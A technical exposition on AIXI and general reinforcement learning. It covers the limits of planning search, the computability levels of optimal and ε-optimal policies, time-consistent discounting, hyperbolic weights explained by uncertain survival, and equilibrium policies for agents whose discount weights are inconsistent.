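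The number of leaves grows this fast because the search treats every history as different. In an MDP, histories that end in the same state have the same future, so a planner can calculate each state's value once for each number of remaining steps. With 100 states, two actions and two possible next states for each action, a depth of 459 requires 459 · 400 = 183,600 terms instead of 10^276 leaves. Hutter also points out that if an environment consists of independent episodes, where actions in one do not affect the next, the agent has to plan only to the end of the current episode. If episodes last five steps, the tree never has more than 1,024 leaves.

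Random sampling helps when there are too many percepts to enumerate. Sparse Sampling (Michael Kearns and colleagues, 2002) uses a simulator to draw a few possible next states for each action. Its running time does not depend on the number of states, but it is still exponential in the effective horizon. According to *Graph Sparse Sampling* (2026), no planner with only a black-box simulator can avoid this in the worst case. The planner proposed in that paper shares sampled states between branches of the tree, and under suitable conditions the number of samples it needs grows only polynomially with the horizon.

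An agent can also learn values instead of searching for them. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an agent that keeps a weighted mixture of predictors. Each predictor maps a history and an action to a probability distribution for the discounted reward over the next H steps. The agent usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward and sometimes acts at random. Kim and Lee prove that for any ε > 0, the agent's settings can be chosen so that its value is within ε of the optimum in the long run, provided that the mixture contains a predictor that is correct about the agent's own rewards. The agent chooses actions without a tree search, but the guarantee does not bound how long learning takes.

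### Why the discount function must be computable

To run the search, a program has to calculate the weights and find the cut-off, so Leike assumes that the discount function is computable. This means that a program can calculate each weight to any precision. Fixed lifetimes and geometric, power and subgeometric weights all meet this assumption.

With Hutter's universal weights 2^−K(t), no computable function of n bounds how far a search must go to leave at most 2^−n of the weight unexamined. The search would have to go past every number that some program shorter than n bits can print, and, as in de Blanc's proof, the largest such number grows faster than every computable function of n.

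The search needs Γ_t to be computable as well as the weights, because its cut-off depends on this infinite sum. Computable weights can have a sum that is not computable. For example, number all computer programs that need no input, and let γ_t be 2^−t plus 2^−j for every program j that stops after exactly t steps. Each weight is computable, and the weights add up to at most 2. A program that could compute Γ_1 could also decide whether program j ever stops, by adding up the weights until the total was less than 2^−j below Γ_1. If program j had not stopped by then, it never would, since stopping later would add at least 2^−j. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this question in general, so Γ_1 is not computable. For all the usual discounts, Γ_t is computable.

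### Levels of computability

The arithmetical hierarchy, a classification from mathematical logic, ranks problems by how far they are from being solvable by an ordinary program. This section uses four of its levels.

1. Computable: a program stops with the right answer, or with a number as precise as requested.
2. Limit computable: a program keeps producing guesses that settle on the right answer in the end, but nobody can tell when they have settled. Whether a given program ever stops is a question of this kind. One guesses "no" and changes the guess if the program stops.
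3. Limit computable for a machine that can consult a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given program stops.
4. Limit computable with a stronger oracle, which answers the same question about machines that have a halting oracle.

*On the Computability of AIXI* proposes that any ideal of a perfect agent should at least be limit computable, because an ordinary computer cannot approximate anything that is not.

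### A known environment

If the environment is known and computable, ε-optimal policies are computable. The agent searches to a finite depth and keeps its rounding errors at step t below a small multiple of γ_t, so that they add up to a small multiple of Γ_t. *On the Computability of AIXI* proves this, but proves only that exactly optimal policies are limit computable. The difference is due to ties between actions, because a program that approximates two real numbers more and more closely will eventually determine which is larger if they differ, but can never confirm that they are equal.

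Suppose the agent sees two programs, P and Q, and must choose left or right once. Left gives reward 1 at every step until P stops, and 0 from then on. Right does the same with Q. This environment is computable, because it only has to run the programs one more step to produce each reward. The best choice is the side whose program runs longer, and if neither program ever stops, the two sides are equally good.

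- An agent that wants to be exactly right can run both programs until one stops and then choose the other side. If neither stops, it never acts.
- With weights 2^−t and ε = 0.01, the agent needs to run the programs for only seven steps. If both are still running, the choice affects less than 1 per cent of the value.
- For a limit-computable policy, the program guesses left, and changes its guess to right if P stops while Q is still running. It changes its guess at most once.

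No program can avoid this difficulty, because there are lists of pairs P and Q for which no program picks a correct side every time. The same thing happens in ordinary games. *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* (Nachbar and Zame, 1996) shows that in many discounted repeated games, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma, some computable strategies have no computable best response. For a player facing such a strategy, the opponent is a known computable environment.

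Ties cause no problem when the values are rational numbers, because a program can compare these exactly. The values are rational in an MDP with finitely many states if the probabilities, rewards and discount factor are all rational. Algorithms for Blackwell optimal policies also depend on exact comparisons.

### Why AIXI is not computable

Suppose some program computed AIXI's actions. One could then build an environment that runs this program on the history so far and gives reward 0 as long as the agent takes the actions the program computes. Once the agent does anything else, the environment gives reward 1 forever.

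This environment is computable, so it has some positive weight w in AIXI's mixture. AIXI always acts as predicted and receives only zeros. It learns to predict its own rewards, so the value it expects falls towards 0 and eventually below w. But every percept has been consistent with this environment, so the environment's weight has not fallen, and deviating has an expected value of at least w. AIXI would therefore deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its actions.

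The argument does not rule out a computable ε-optimal policy, because w may be smaller than ε. Leike rules one out only for some choices of the mixture weights. He gives a large weight to an environment that signals a number n and then offers two actions. One gives reward 1/2 forever. The other gives reward 1 forever if program n stops, and otherwise the environment produces no further percepts. The rest of the mixture has too little weight to reverse the choice, so one can tell from any policy within 1/9 of the optimum whether program n stops.

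Approximating AIXI in the limit is easier. A program can approximate the mixture's probability of a history from below. The probability of the next percept is a quotient of two such numbers, so its approximations can move up or down, but they converge. The optimal values are therefore also limit computable. To obtain an ε-optimal policy, the program can keep its current action until another action's estimated value is higher by a fixed margin. Since the estimates converge, it changes the action only finitely often. An exactly optimal policy requires recognising ties between numbers known only as limits, which adds a level in the arithmetical hierarchy.

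For one specially built mixture, Leike proves that this extra level is necessary. One action gives reward 1 forever in every environment. The other does so in each of infinitely many environments only if a certain search succeeds in that environment, so the two actions tie only if all the searches succeed. The proof assumes that the agent takes the uncertain action in a tie. An agent that always took the safe action would be optimal here without determining whether all the searches succeed, so the result concerns a fixed rule for breaking ties.

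Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, use the freedom to break ties in any way. Their players consult a reflective oracle, which answers whether a program outputs 1 with more than a given probability, even if the program consults the same oracle. When the probability is exactly the given one, the oracle may answer at random. Wyeth and colleagues construct a class of strategies that contains all computable ones and optimal responses to mixtures of its own members, and show that this class can be limit computable. This does not lower AIXI's level, because AIXI's mixture contains different environments.

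### Recursive and iterative value

AIXI's level also depends on how one defines value when the interaction can end. The recursive definition follows the Bellman equation and counts every reward that the agent receives. The iterative definition, which Hutter used originally, takes the expected total reward up to step m over only the histories that last until step m, and then lets m grow, so it omits the rewards in any history that ends. The two definitions agree if the interaction is certain to continue, as it is in a known environment whose probabilities sum to 1.

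Suppose an environment gives a reward of 1 at every step, but before each reward it searches for a number with a certain property. If there is no such number, the search never ends and the agent receives nothing more. If rewards are weighted by 2^−t and the first five searches succeed but the sixth does not, the recursive value is 31/32 and the iterative value is 0. After five successes, an observer knows that the recursive value lies between 31/32 and 1. The iterative value could still be 0 or 1, and determining which requires knowing whether all the infinitely many remaining searches succeed. With a fixed lifetime, only finitely many searches matter, so the choice of definition does not change the level in the arithmetical hierarchy.

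*On the Computability of AIXI* gives the following levels.

| Agent | Lifetime | Definition of value | Optimal policy | ε-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows its computable environment | Fixed or infinite | Either | 2 | 1 |
| AIXI | Fixed | Either | 3 | 2 |
| AIXI | Infinite, discounted | Recursive | 3 | 2 |
| AIXI | Infinite, discounted | Iterative | 4 | 3 |

The levels in the table are upper bounds. For the last row, the paper proves that with some choices of the mixture's weights, even ε-optimal policies are not limit computable. So only the recursive definition guarantees a limit-computable ε-optimal AIXI with an infinite horizon. ε can shrink towards 0 over time at any computable rate.

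### Approximating the value from below

Wyeth and Hutter prove a stronger result about the value itself. It applies when the utility of a history is non-negative, continuous and, like the mixture, lower semicomputable, which means that a program can produce estimates that rise towards it and never exceed it. If one evaluates policies with the Choquet integral, the optimal value at the start is then also lower semicomputable. A program can approximate it by estimating the values of more and more policies in parallel and keeping the highest estimate so far.

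The result covers the recursive value whenever it equals the Choquet value. With negative rewards, the result can fail if one treats missing probability as death. As the program finds more of the probability of later histories, it also counts more losses, so its estimates can fall.

This does not lower the level of the ε-optimal policy, because to choose an action the agent must compare two numbers that it can approximate only from below, and either may still rise by an unknown amount. Wyeth and Hutter think the result could be useful in proofs that AIXItl converges to AIXI. AIXItl is Hutter's version of AIXI with limits on program length and running time, and it relies on programs that provably never overestimate their own value.

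*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI's incomputability as the theory's main difficulty, and adds that some algorithms approximate AIXI from below and improve with more computing power. An estimate from below guarantees a minimum value but does not bound the distance to the optimum.

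## Testing whether the agent will keep to its plan

An agent that can reconsider at every step may not carry out the policy it computed at the start. If the weight on each step's reward is fixed, the agent has no reason to change its mind, because it always compares the remaining rewards in the same way. It may change its mind if the weights depend on its age. Let w_k(t) be the weight that the agent at age k gives to the reward at step t ≥ k. At each age k, a naive policy takes the action that looks best under the weights w_k.

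### Weights that move with the agent

The agent that counts only the current and next rewards, without discounting either, never stops in the waiting problem and earns 0.

| Step | Stop now | Wait and stop at the next step | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | Wait |
| 2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | Wait |
| 3 | 3/4 | 4/5 | Wait |
| 100 | 100/101 | 101/102 | Wait |

At step 2 the agent turns down the reward of 2/3 that it waited for at step 1. A longer window does not help. An agent that counts rewards over the next 1,000 steps always plans to stop at the last of them, but the window moves forward with each step, so the agent never stops.

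Lattimore and Hutter point out that many game-playing programs also search to a fixed depth. This rarely seems to cause serious trouble, presumably because few strategic games reward a player for endlessly delaying.

Hyperbolic weights have no cut-off, but they also move with the agent. They are

w_k(t) = 1/(1 + κ(t − k)),

where a larger κ makes the agent more impatient. Suppose that a step is a week and κ is 1, and that the agent can have either 20 on some date or 50 three weeks after that date.

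| When the 20 is due | Value of the 20 | Value of the 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 20 | 12.5 |
| In 1 week | 10 | 10 |
| In 4 weeks | 4 | 6.25 |
| In 3 years (156 weeks) | 0.13 | 0.31 |

Three years ahead, the agent prefers the 50, but its preference reverses when the 20 is less than a week away. A trader could exploit this. Suppose the agent holds a promise of 20 in three years. It swaps this for a promise of 50 due three weeks after the 20. On the day the 20 would have been due, it values the 50 at only 12.5, so it sells the new promise back for 13. The agent agrees to both trades and ends up with 13 instead of 20.

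With geometric weights, the reward of 50 is better exactly when γ³ is above 0.4, however far away the two dates are. Whether the agent is patient or impatient, its preference does not reverse as the dates approach.

An agent with hyperbolic weights keeps its plan in some problems. With κ = 0.01, an agent that faces the waiting problem at age 1 plans to stop at step 10, where the reward is worth 0.834, slightly more than the 0.833 at steps 9 and 11. When step 10 comes, it stops. A test in one environment can therefore reveal weights that cause reversals, but an agent that passes may still abandon its plan in another environment.

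### The condition on the weights

For this reason the definition of time consistency covers all environments. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, call the weights time-consistent if, in every environment, the agents of any two ages j and k have the same optimal policies from the later of the two ages onwards. Their theorem says that this holds exactly when, for every age k, there is a positive number α_k such that

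w_k(t) = α_k · w_1(t) for every t ≥ k.

In other words, an older agent may scale all its remaining weights up or down, but it must keep their ratios.

One direction of the proof is short. If the condition holds, every policy's value from step k onwards under w_k is α_k times its value under w_1. Multiplying all values by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged, so the optimal policies are the same.

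For the other direction, suppose that the condition fails at some age k. Then one of two things must be true.

- At some step t from k onwards, one of the weights w_1(t) and w_k(t) is zero and the other is positive. Let the agent choose at step k between a reward of 1 at step t and no reward at all. Under the zero weight both choices are optimal, but under the positive weight only taking the reward is.
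- The weights are zero at the same steps, but there are two steps t_1 < t_2, both from k onwards and both with positive weight, at which the ratios w_1(t_2)/w_1(t_1) and w_k(t_2)/w_k(t_1) differ. Choose a number r between these ratios, and let the agent choose at step k between a reward of r at step t_1 and a reward of 1 at step t_2. The earlier reward is better exactly when r exceeds the ratio. So the agents of ages 1 and k want different rewards.

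If r is greater than 1, dividing both rewards by r brings them into the permitted range without changing the choice.

The two examples above follow this pattern. The choice between 20 and 50 has r = 0.4. Under hyperbolic weights, the ratio of the weights on two dates three weeks apart is 157/160, or 0.98, when the first date is 156 weeks away, and 1/4 when the first date arrives. The value 0.4 lies between these ratios. With the two-step window, the ratio of the weights on steps 3 and 2 is 0 at age 1 and 1 at age 2. The rewards for stopping at those steps have the ratio (2/3)/(3/4) = 8/9, which also lies between the two weight ratios.

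Weights that depend only on the calendar date satisfy the condition with α_k = 1. These include fixed-lifetime, power, subgeometric and near-harmonic weights, as well as geometric weights written as γ^t.

An agent can keep to its plan even if its discount rate changes over time. Rasmusen, in *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*, lists the belief that this requires a constant rate among the common mistakes. With weights t^−2, for example, the agent discounts by 75 per cent between steps 1 and 2 and by about 2 per cent between steps 100 and 101, yet it never abandons a plan.

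### Why sliding weights must be geometric

Sliding weights depend only on the delay, so the agent of age 2 gives step t the weight that the agent of age 1 gives step t − 1. If the weights are also time-consistent, then for every t from 2 onwards

α_2 · w_1(t) = w_2(t) = w_1(t − 1).

Each weight is therefore the previous one divided by α_2, and the weights are geometric with γ = 1/α_2. No other sliding weights pass.

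This is a discrete version of what Strotz proved for a consumer who spreads a fixed stock over time. The consumer's best plan equalises weighted marginal utility across dates, which is the weight of each date times the extra utility from a little more consumption then. If the utility of consuming an amount C is ln C, the best plan divides the stock in proportion to the weights. With a stock of 11 and hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 over three periods, the plan is to consume 6, 3 and 2. After the first period, 5 units remain. The consumer now gives the remaining periods weights of 1 and 1/2, and so divides the 5 units into 3.33 and 1.67 instead of 3 and 2. With a stock of 7 and geometric weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/4, the plan is 4, 2 and 1, and a consumer who reconsiders after the first period still chooses 2 and 1.

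Strotz also separates two reasons for weighting a date differently. Champagne on 26 September may matter more because the day is near, or because it is one's birthday. The weight of a birthday does not change as the day approaches, so it causes no conflict between earlier and later plans. Strotz puts this weight into the utility function, which he allows to depend on the date in any way. Only the weight that depends on how far away the date is has to be geometric. The product of a geometric factor and an arbitrary function of the date can be any list of positive calendar weights, so his result and Lattimore and Hutter's allow the same preferences.

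A result by Burness, which Halevy (2005) cites in *Diminishing Impatience*, came between the two. Burness let the weight depend on both the planning date and the consumption date, and showed that a naive consumer keeps to the plan only if the weight is a function of the planning date times a function of the consumption date, which is the form α_k · w_1(t).

Ko and Huh (2026), in *Beyond the Bellman Recursion*, express the condition in terms of the recursion that planning algorithms use. Let D(s, t) be the factor by which the agent at time s discounts a reward at time t. The Bellman recursion requires D(s, t) = D(s, u) · D(u, t) for every time u in between, so that discounting in two stages gives the same result as discounting once. For positive weights scaled so that an immediate reward has weight 1, this is Lattimore and Hutter's condition. Hyperbolic weights with κ = 1 violate it, because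 discounting over two weeks at once gives a factor of 1/3, while discounting over one week twice gives 1/4. Ko and Huh treat dependence on the delay alone as a separate property, so there are four possible combinations of the two properties.

| Weights | Depend only on the delay | Keep their ratios as the agent ages | Planning in an MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | Yes | Yes | The recursion works, and one action per state is enough |
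| Power, fixed lifetime | No | Yes | The recursion works, but the best action can depend on the step |
| Hyperbolic, moving window | Yes | No | The recursion fails |
| Hyperbolic with κ rising with age | No | No | The recursion fails, and the agent's impatience changes as well |

A hyperbolic agent can keep to its plans if its κ falls with age. If κ equals 1/k at age k, the weight on step t is 1/(1 + (t − k)/k) = k/t. The factor k doesn't affect how the agent ranks plans, so it ranks them by the same weights 1/t at every age, even though its discounting always looks hyperbolic to an observer.

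### What a small inconsistency costs

A computer rounds its numbers, so even an agent with geometric weights may satisfy the condition only approximately. Lattimore and Hutter bound the damage. They measure the difference between the weights at ages k and k + 1 by

Δ_k = Σ_{i ≥ k+1} |w_k(i) − w_{k+1}(i)|.

For a tolerance ε, let m be the first step from which no policy has more than ε left to gain in expectation, as judged by the weights at age 1. Their continuity theorem says that a naive agent loses at most

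ε + Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_{m−1}

compared with carrying out its original best plan, where the weights at age 1 again measure the loss.

Let π_k be the policy that acts naively before step k and from then on follows the plan that is best under w_k, so π_1 is the original plan. Consider the value of π_1 minus the value of π_{m−1}. Both policies take the same first action, and expected rewards lie between 0 and 1, so replacing w_1 with w_2 changes this difference by at most Δ_1. Replacing π_1 with π_2 then cannot reduce the difference, because π_2 is at least as good as π_1 under w_2. Next, replacing w_2 with w_3 changes the difference by at most Δ_2, and π_3 can take the place of π_2. This continues until π_{m−1} is compared with itself and the difference is zero. So π_{m−1} falls short of the original plan by at most the sum of the Δ_k. The naive policy acts like π_{m−1} before step m, and the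 rewards from then on are worth at most ε, so the naive policy falls short by at most that sum plus ε.

Suppose an agent uses the weights 0.9^t but looks only 50 steps ahead. From age k to the next, its window gains one date, which has weight 0.9^(k+50). With ε = 0, these added weights sum to about 0.05 over the first 50 ages, while the weights of all steps sum to 9. The agent therefore loses at most about half a per cent of that total by changing its plans. The general bound for cut-off searches gives about the same loss, so the theorem adds little in this case.

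It is more useful for rounding errors, which can affect every weight at once. If every weight is wrong by at most one part in a million, Δ_k is at most 0.000002 times the sum of 0.9^i from step k + 1 onwards. The sum of Δ_k over all ages is then less than 0.0002, compared with the same total weight of 9.

The theorem gives no useful guarantee for the agent that gives full weight to two steps. Every Δ_k is 1, and with ε = 0 the bound is 2, which is the agent's total weight at age 1. The agent's actual loss in the waiting problem is 2/3.

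The bound cannot be much improved in general. Lattimore and Hutter construct a case in which the loss comes arbitrarily close to it. In the version with m = 10, the agent can start a job at any step, and the job pays at every step through step 9. The later the agent starts, the higher the pay per step, but all the rates lie between 1 − α and 1, where α is tiny. At each age k up to 8, the agent gives weight 1 to each of the steps k + 1 to 9 and weight 0 to the current step. At age 1 it plans to start at step 2 and earn 1 − α at each of eight steps. At step 2 it no longer counts that step's pay, so it sees no loss in waiting one more step, and waiting raises the rate. It keeps waiting until all the steps it valued at age 1 have passed. It loses 8(1 − α), and the sum of the Δ_k is 8 + 2α.

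### An unknown risk of death

Hyperbolic weights may look like a mistake, but Peter Sozou (1998) showed how they can arise from maximising expected reward. As in the derivation of power weights from an unknown risk of death, the agent averages geometric weights, here e^(−λt), over the possible values of the risk λ. The risk may also be that the promised reward disappears. According to *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, the average is exactly hyperbolic when

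∫ f(λ) e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + κt),

where f is the density of the agent's beliefs about λ. The density (1/κ)e^(−λ/κ) satisfies this equation. It has the mean κ, so the most impatient agents are those that expect the highest risk.

Such an agent may prefer 20 now to 50 in three weeks, but 50 in three years and three weeks to 20 in three years. If it is still alive after three years, it has evidence that λ is low. It now weights a later date t by its chance of surviving to t, given that it has survived so far. With κ = 1 and 156 weeks behind it, the weight for a delay of three weeks is 157/160, or about 0.98, instead of 1/4. The 50 is then worth about 49, so the agent waits for it as planned.

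An agent that did not update would use 1/4 again and take the 20. The reversal in the trader example therefore comes from applying a newborn agent's weights at every age. With updating, the weight at age k is w_1(t)/w_1(k), where w_1(t) is the original chance of surviving to t. The ratio between any two of these weights is the same at every age, so they pass the test for any f.

Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, work this out for a gamma distribution over λ with shape a and rate β. The probability of surviving to time t is 1/(1 + t/β)^a, and the expected risk for an agent still alive at t is a/(β + t). The survival probabilities are Sozou's hyperbolic weights when a = 1, and the variant with a finite sum when a > 1. The optimal policy in their model depends on elapsed time as well as the state, because an agent that has survived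 longer should act more patiently.

Halevy allows any process of death and adds a pure preference for earlier rewards, which would remain if survival were certain. He proves that an agent that updates its beliefs keeps to its plan if and only if this pure preference is geometric. The theorem follows from the condition on ratios. The weight at age k is the pure preference for a delay of t − k, multiplied by the chance of reaching t and divided by the chance of reaching k. The chance of reaching t depends only on the date, and the chance of reaching k only rescales the weights, so neither affects consistency. The remaining factor, the pure preference, is a sliding weight, so it must be geometric.

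Halevy uses this to question the evidence about people. Many experiments have found that people mind a given delay less when it lies further in the future. As far as he knew in 2005, however, all of them had questioned people at a single point in time, so none had observed anyone abandoning a plan. If the risk that a promise will be broken falls over time, that would explain the answers without any inconsistency. When a stranger makes a new offer three years later, the earlier years are no evidence that this stranger will keep the promise, so it can be reasonable to be as wary as the first time.

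A weakness of the account is that it requires the risk of dying to fall over time, but after childhood the risk rises with age. Halevy answers with a model in which people differ in frailty and do not know their own. Aging raises everyone's risk, but surviving is evidence of being robust. If the second effect is larger, a person's expected risk falls.

The argument also depends on what the agent is uncertain about. Suppose it doesn't know whether its own discount factor should be 0.5 or 0.9, considers both equally likely and averages the two weights. Surviving gives it no evidence about which is right. If it applies the average afresh at every age, delaying a reward by one step cuts its weight by 30 per cent when the delay starts now and by 10 per cent when it starts ten steps from now. These sliding weights are not geometric, so the agent will abandon some of its plans. Halevy reports that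 Azfar made this objection to a model by Weitzman with an unknown discount rate.

### Experiments with planning and learning agents

Lamont and colleagues looked for changes of plan in AIXIjs, a browser-based simulator for general reinforcement learning. Their agent had the same choice as in the test of growing horizons, between a reward of 4 at once and a reward of 1,000 at the sixth step of a path. For geometric and hyperbolic weights, it planned ten steps ahead, using 10,000 random simulations per decision. At every step of a 200-step run, they compared the agent's action with the one its previous plan had scheduled for that step.

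| Weights | Settings | Actions that broke the previous plan |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | γ from 0.1 to 1.0 | None |
| Hyperbolic | κ from 1.0 to 3.0 | All 200 at κ = 1.8, none at the other settings |
| Power | t^−1.01 | None |

At κ = 1.8, the agent's plan at every step was to take the small reward once and then follow the path. It never started on the path, so it collected only the small rewards.

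This is the failure of the two-step window in a different setting, but the value of κ at which it occurred is doubtful. Lamont and colleagues report that the agent took only small rewards up to κ = 1.8 and followed the path at higher values, although by their own formula a larger κ makes an agent more impatient. At κ = 1.8, the formula gives starting on the path at once a value of 1,000/(1 + 5 · 1.8) = 100, and taking the small reward first a value of 4 + 1,000/(1 + 6 · 1.8), or about 89. An exact planner would start immediately at every setting they tried, and would put the path off forever only at values of κ above about 8. The program's parameter probably did not work as the formula describes. The experiment shows that a planning agent can procrastinate forever, but not which hyperbolic weights make it do so.

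The test checks each action only against the plan from one step earlier, so it can miss a slow drift away from older plans. Lamont and colleagues chose this test because the later part of each plan was unreliable near the ten-step cut-off.

Learning systems have run into the same problem. Fedus and colleagues (2019) introduced hyperbolic discounting into deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks estimate the values. They learned values for many geometric discount factors at once and combined them. Their agent chose its action from the current state alone, regardless of elapsed time. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) argue in *Decoupling Time and Risk* that choosing actions this way breaks time consistency. Under weights of 1/(1 + t), counted from the start of the task, a one-step delay multiplies a reward's weight by 1/2 at the beginning and by 10/11 after nine steps. An agent that can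 have either 1 at some step or 1.1 a step later should therefore take the 1 early in the task and the 1.1 once more than nine steps have passed, but a policy that depends only on the state can't make that switch.

Moghimi and colleagues keep the discount weights attached to the steps of the task and let the policy depend on the step. Their agent reached high returns faster than the earlier method in a simple environment and did better on Atari games. They find the best policy by working backwards from a known last step, because the usual infinite-horizon method requires the one-step discount factor to stay a fixed amount below 1, and with hyperbolic weights it approaches 1. For tasks without end, they use the chosen weights up to a planning horizon, then switch to geometric weights and a policy that does not depend on the step. They prove a bound on the resulting loss.

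## Choosing a policy when the discount function is inconsistent

If the relative weights an agent gives to future rewards change as it ages, the plan that looks best today may not look best tomorrow. One can treat the agent at each step as a separate self that chooses one action and judges the future by that step's weights. The agent can then act naively, starting on the plan that looks best now as if its later selves would agree. It can bind its later selves to that plan. Or it can treat them as players in a game, predict what they will do, and choose its action accordingly.

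### Three policies for one problem

Lattimore and Hutter give an example with three steps. At step 1 the agent chooses between a reward of 4 with nothing afterwards and a reward of 1 with another choice at step 2. That second choice is between a reward of 3 with nothing afterwards and a reward of 1 followed by 3 at step 3. At step 1 the agent gives the three steps weights of 2, 1 and 2, but at step 2 it gives steps 2 and 3 weights of 3 and 1.

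| Rewards | Value to the first self | Value to the second self |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | 8 | – |
| 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

The first self prefers the last row. A naive agent therefore gives up the safe reward of 4, but at step 2 it prefers to take the 3 immediately, so the first self gets a value of 5 instead of 9. If the agent can bind its second self to the plan, it gets the 9. Otherwise, it should expect a value of only 5 from giving up the safe reward, and so take that reward, which is worth 8 to the first self.

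By the first self's weights, binding is never worse than the alternatives, because a bound agent follows the policy that is best by those weights. But the agent needs some way to remove its later options. Lattimore and Hutter mention a recovering alcoholic who pours the drink away in the morning, knowing that the evening will be harder. In the numerical example, binding is worth 1 more to the first self than the safe reward. Since that self gives step 1 the weight 2, it would give up as much as half a unit of reward at step 1 to remove the second self's choice. The second self would object, because it gets 6 when bound and 9 when free.

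### Consistent planning in economics

Strotz's consumer, who divides a stock over time, faces the same problem. Robert Pollak's *Consistent Planning* (1968) shows that predicting one's later selves sometimes changes nothing. With logarithmic utility, a stock of 11 and hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the consumer eats 6 in the first period whether or not they foresee their change of plan, because the later self's division of the rest does not affect the best amount to leave. With other utilities, the amounts eaten differ. If the utility of an amount C is √C and the stock is 49, a naive consumer eats 36 in the first period and one who foresees the change eats 36.15, since the rest is worth slightly less when a later self will divide it badly.

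Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari asked in 1973 when a consistent plan exists if tastes change. Much of the later work uses a simple form of inconsistent weights, called quasi-hyperbolic, in which the current reward has weight 1 and a reward k steps ahead has weight βδ^k, with β below 1. Edmund Phelps and Pollak had used them in 1968 for saving by successive generations, and David Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997) applied them to a single consumer. Such a consumer discounts at a constant rate between future dates, and departs from its plans only because every date eventually becomes the present. In Laibson's model, the consumer can restrict its later choices by holding an asset that takes time to sell.

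An agent can also do worse by correctly predicting what its later selves will choose. Suppose β is 1/2 and δ is 1, and the agent can stop at one of four steps for a reward of 20, 32, 52 or 88.

- A naive agent waits at steps 1 and 2 because it counts on the 88, which is worth 44 to it. At step 3 it prefers 52 now to 44, and stops.
- An agent that looks ahead knows that its third self will take the 52. Its second self therefore compares 32 now with half of 52, and stops. Its first self compares 20 now with half of 32, and stops at once.

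The naive agent collects 52, which its first self values at 26. The agent that predicts its own later choices collects 20, because its first self would prefer to wait for the 52 but correctly expects the second self to stop too early.

### Equilibrium policies and why they exist

A policy is an equilibrium if, after every history, the self that acts there cannot raise its own value by changing its action while all the other selves follow the policy. This must hold even after histories the policy never reaches, so the policy cannot depend on a later self doing something it would not want to do when the time came.

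If the problem has a last step, working backwards gives an equilibrium. The last self takes its best action after every history, the self before it takes its best action given what the last self will do, and so on. An endless problem has no last self to start from, but Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium still exists under the assumptions that guarantee an optimal policy, if the weights of every age satisfy the condition on late rewards.

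For each n, let π_n be an equilibrium policy for the changed problem in which the environment pays nothing after step n. The space of policies is compact, so some subsequence of these policies converges to a policy π. Suppose the self at step t considers a different action from the one π prescribes, and let R be the total weight this self gives to all steps from some later step m onwards. Some π_n with n ≥ m agrees with π before step m. Changing what happens from step m onwards changes any of this self's values by at most R. The deviation gains nothing against π_n in the changed problem, so it gains at most 2R against π in the original problem. If this self's weights have a finite sum, R tends to zero as m grows, so the deviation gains nothing.

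In the waiting problem with a window of two steps, each self counts the current and the next reward in full. If the environment gives no reward after step n, the self at step n stops because waiting would gain it nothing. The self at step n − 1 waits for that reward. The self at step n − 2 would get nothing within its window by waiting, so it stops. The policies π_n therefore stop at odd steps when n is odd and at even steps when n is even. The sequence does not converge, but its odd-n and even-n subsequences do, and both limits are equilibria.

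The theorem does not cover the waiting problem with equal weights, which has no equilibrium. In an equilibrium, each self's value would have to be at least that of every later self, because each self could wait and get what the next self gets. Every later self could stop, so the value would have to be at least s/(s+1) for every s, and therefore at least 1, which is impossible because no policy earns 1.

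### More than one equilibrium

With the two-step window, the policy that stops at odd steps gives the first self 1/2, and the policy that stops at even steps gives it 2/3. These are the only deterministic equilibria, because a self should wait exactly when the next one will stop. Both are better than the naive policy, which earns 0.

Randomised policies add equilibria. If the self at each step t from 3 onwards stops with probability 1 − 1/t², then every self from step 2 onwards values waiting and stopping equally, so the second self may stop with any probability p. If p is above 3/4, the first self waits and expects (2/3)p. The value of an equilibrium to the first self can therefore be anything from 1/2 to 2/3.

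Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first self, because it moves first, can choose its favourite equilibrium by waiting. But the second self could reason the same way. It prefers the equilibrium in which the third self stops for 3/4, so it would wait too, as would every later self. If every self picks its favourite equilibrium, the agent waits forever, just as the naive agent does. A further principle is needed to keep the second self to the equilibrium the first self chose, and the definition does not include one.

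Equilibria can differ in value when one self is indifferent between two outcomes that another self values differently. If no self is ever indifferent between two policies, the equilibrium is unique. Lattimore and Hutter leave open how to choose among several equilibria, and count this as a reason to use time-consistent weights.

### An equilibrium need not maximise anything

Lattimore and Hutter construct a problem to show that there may be no other, compromise list of weights for which an equilibrium policy is optimal. At step 1 a fair coin sends the agent to situation A or situation B. The agent then faces nearly the same choice as in their first example, but at steps 2 and 3, with the same weights moved one step later.

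| Situation | Safe reward | Continue, then stop | Continue twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 0, 0 | 1, 3, 0 | 1, 1, 3 |
| B | 4, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 3 |

In A, the agent takes the safe reward because its next self would take the 3. In B, the next self has no such temptation and chooses to continue, so the agent gives up the safe 4 and gets 1, 1, 3. An agent with one fixed list of weights should not behave like this. Both 4, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 3 are available in each situation, so if the agent strictly prefers one of them in A, it prefers the same one in B.

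The argument does not rule out an indifferent agent. With weights of 3, 3 and 2 on the three steps, both sequences are worth 12, and so is 1, 3, 0. The equilibrium policy is therefore optimal for these weights if the agent breaks the ties in the right way. Raising the safe reward in B from 4 to 4.2 removes this possibility. The agent still gives up the safe reward in the equilibrium, since it is worth 8.4 and the alternative is worth 9. But a fixed list of weights would have to make 1, 1, 3 worth no more than 4 and at least as much as 4.2, which is possible only if all the weights are zero.

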